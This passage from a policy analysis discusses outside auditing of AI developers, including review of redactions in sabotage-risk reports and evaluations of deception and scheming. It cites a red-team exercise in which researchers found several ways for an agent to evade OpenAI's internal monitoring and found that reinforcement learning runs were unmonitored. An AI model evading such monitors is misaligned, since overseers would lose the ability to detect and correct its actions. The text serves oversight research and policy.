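One remedy is to have an outsider judge the redactions. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted original and assessed the redactions against four criteria, including whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons. The Illinois Act gives the auditor unredacted versions of published documents but does not require an opinion on what the developer removed. Adding that task would take little extra work, because the auditor will already have read both versions.

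The new arrangements also go beyond the testing that AI companies have let outsiders do for years. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent evaluations before release, in which outside teams use their own methods to assess a particular ability. For GPT-5, these evaluations covered subjects such as deception, hacking and planning laboratory work. Such an evaluation can show that a model is dangerous without showing whether the company's monitors would detect its misbehavior.

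Outside researchers working inside a company can test its monitors directly. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes how two researchers, from METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it, and found that reinforcement learning runs had no monitoring when the tests began. A compliance auditor would have reported the lack of monitoring only if OpenAI had promised to monitor those runs.

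Auditors with deep access can still fail to check the right things. FAA inspectors had full access to Boeing's factory but did not audit the instruction on removals. The assessors at OpenAI have an agreed scope. If that scope matched Apollo's published assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, which covered deception, scheming and sabotage, it would not include the filters against biological weapons. METR also works with both companies, so a security breach there could expose the secrets of two rivals.

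An Illinois auditor could hire people with these skills as subcontractors, as Homewood and colleagues recommend. The auditor would still have to decide that trying to defeat a filter is part of a compliance audit, and the developer could object that the Act does not require it.
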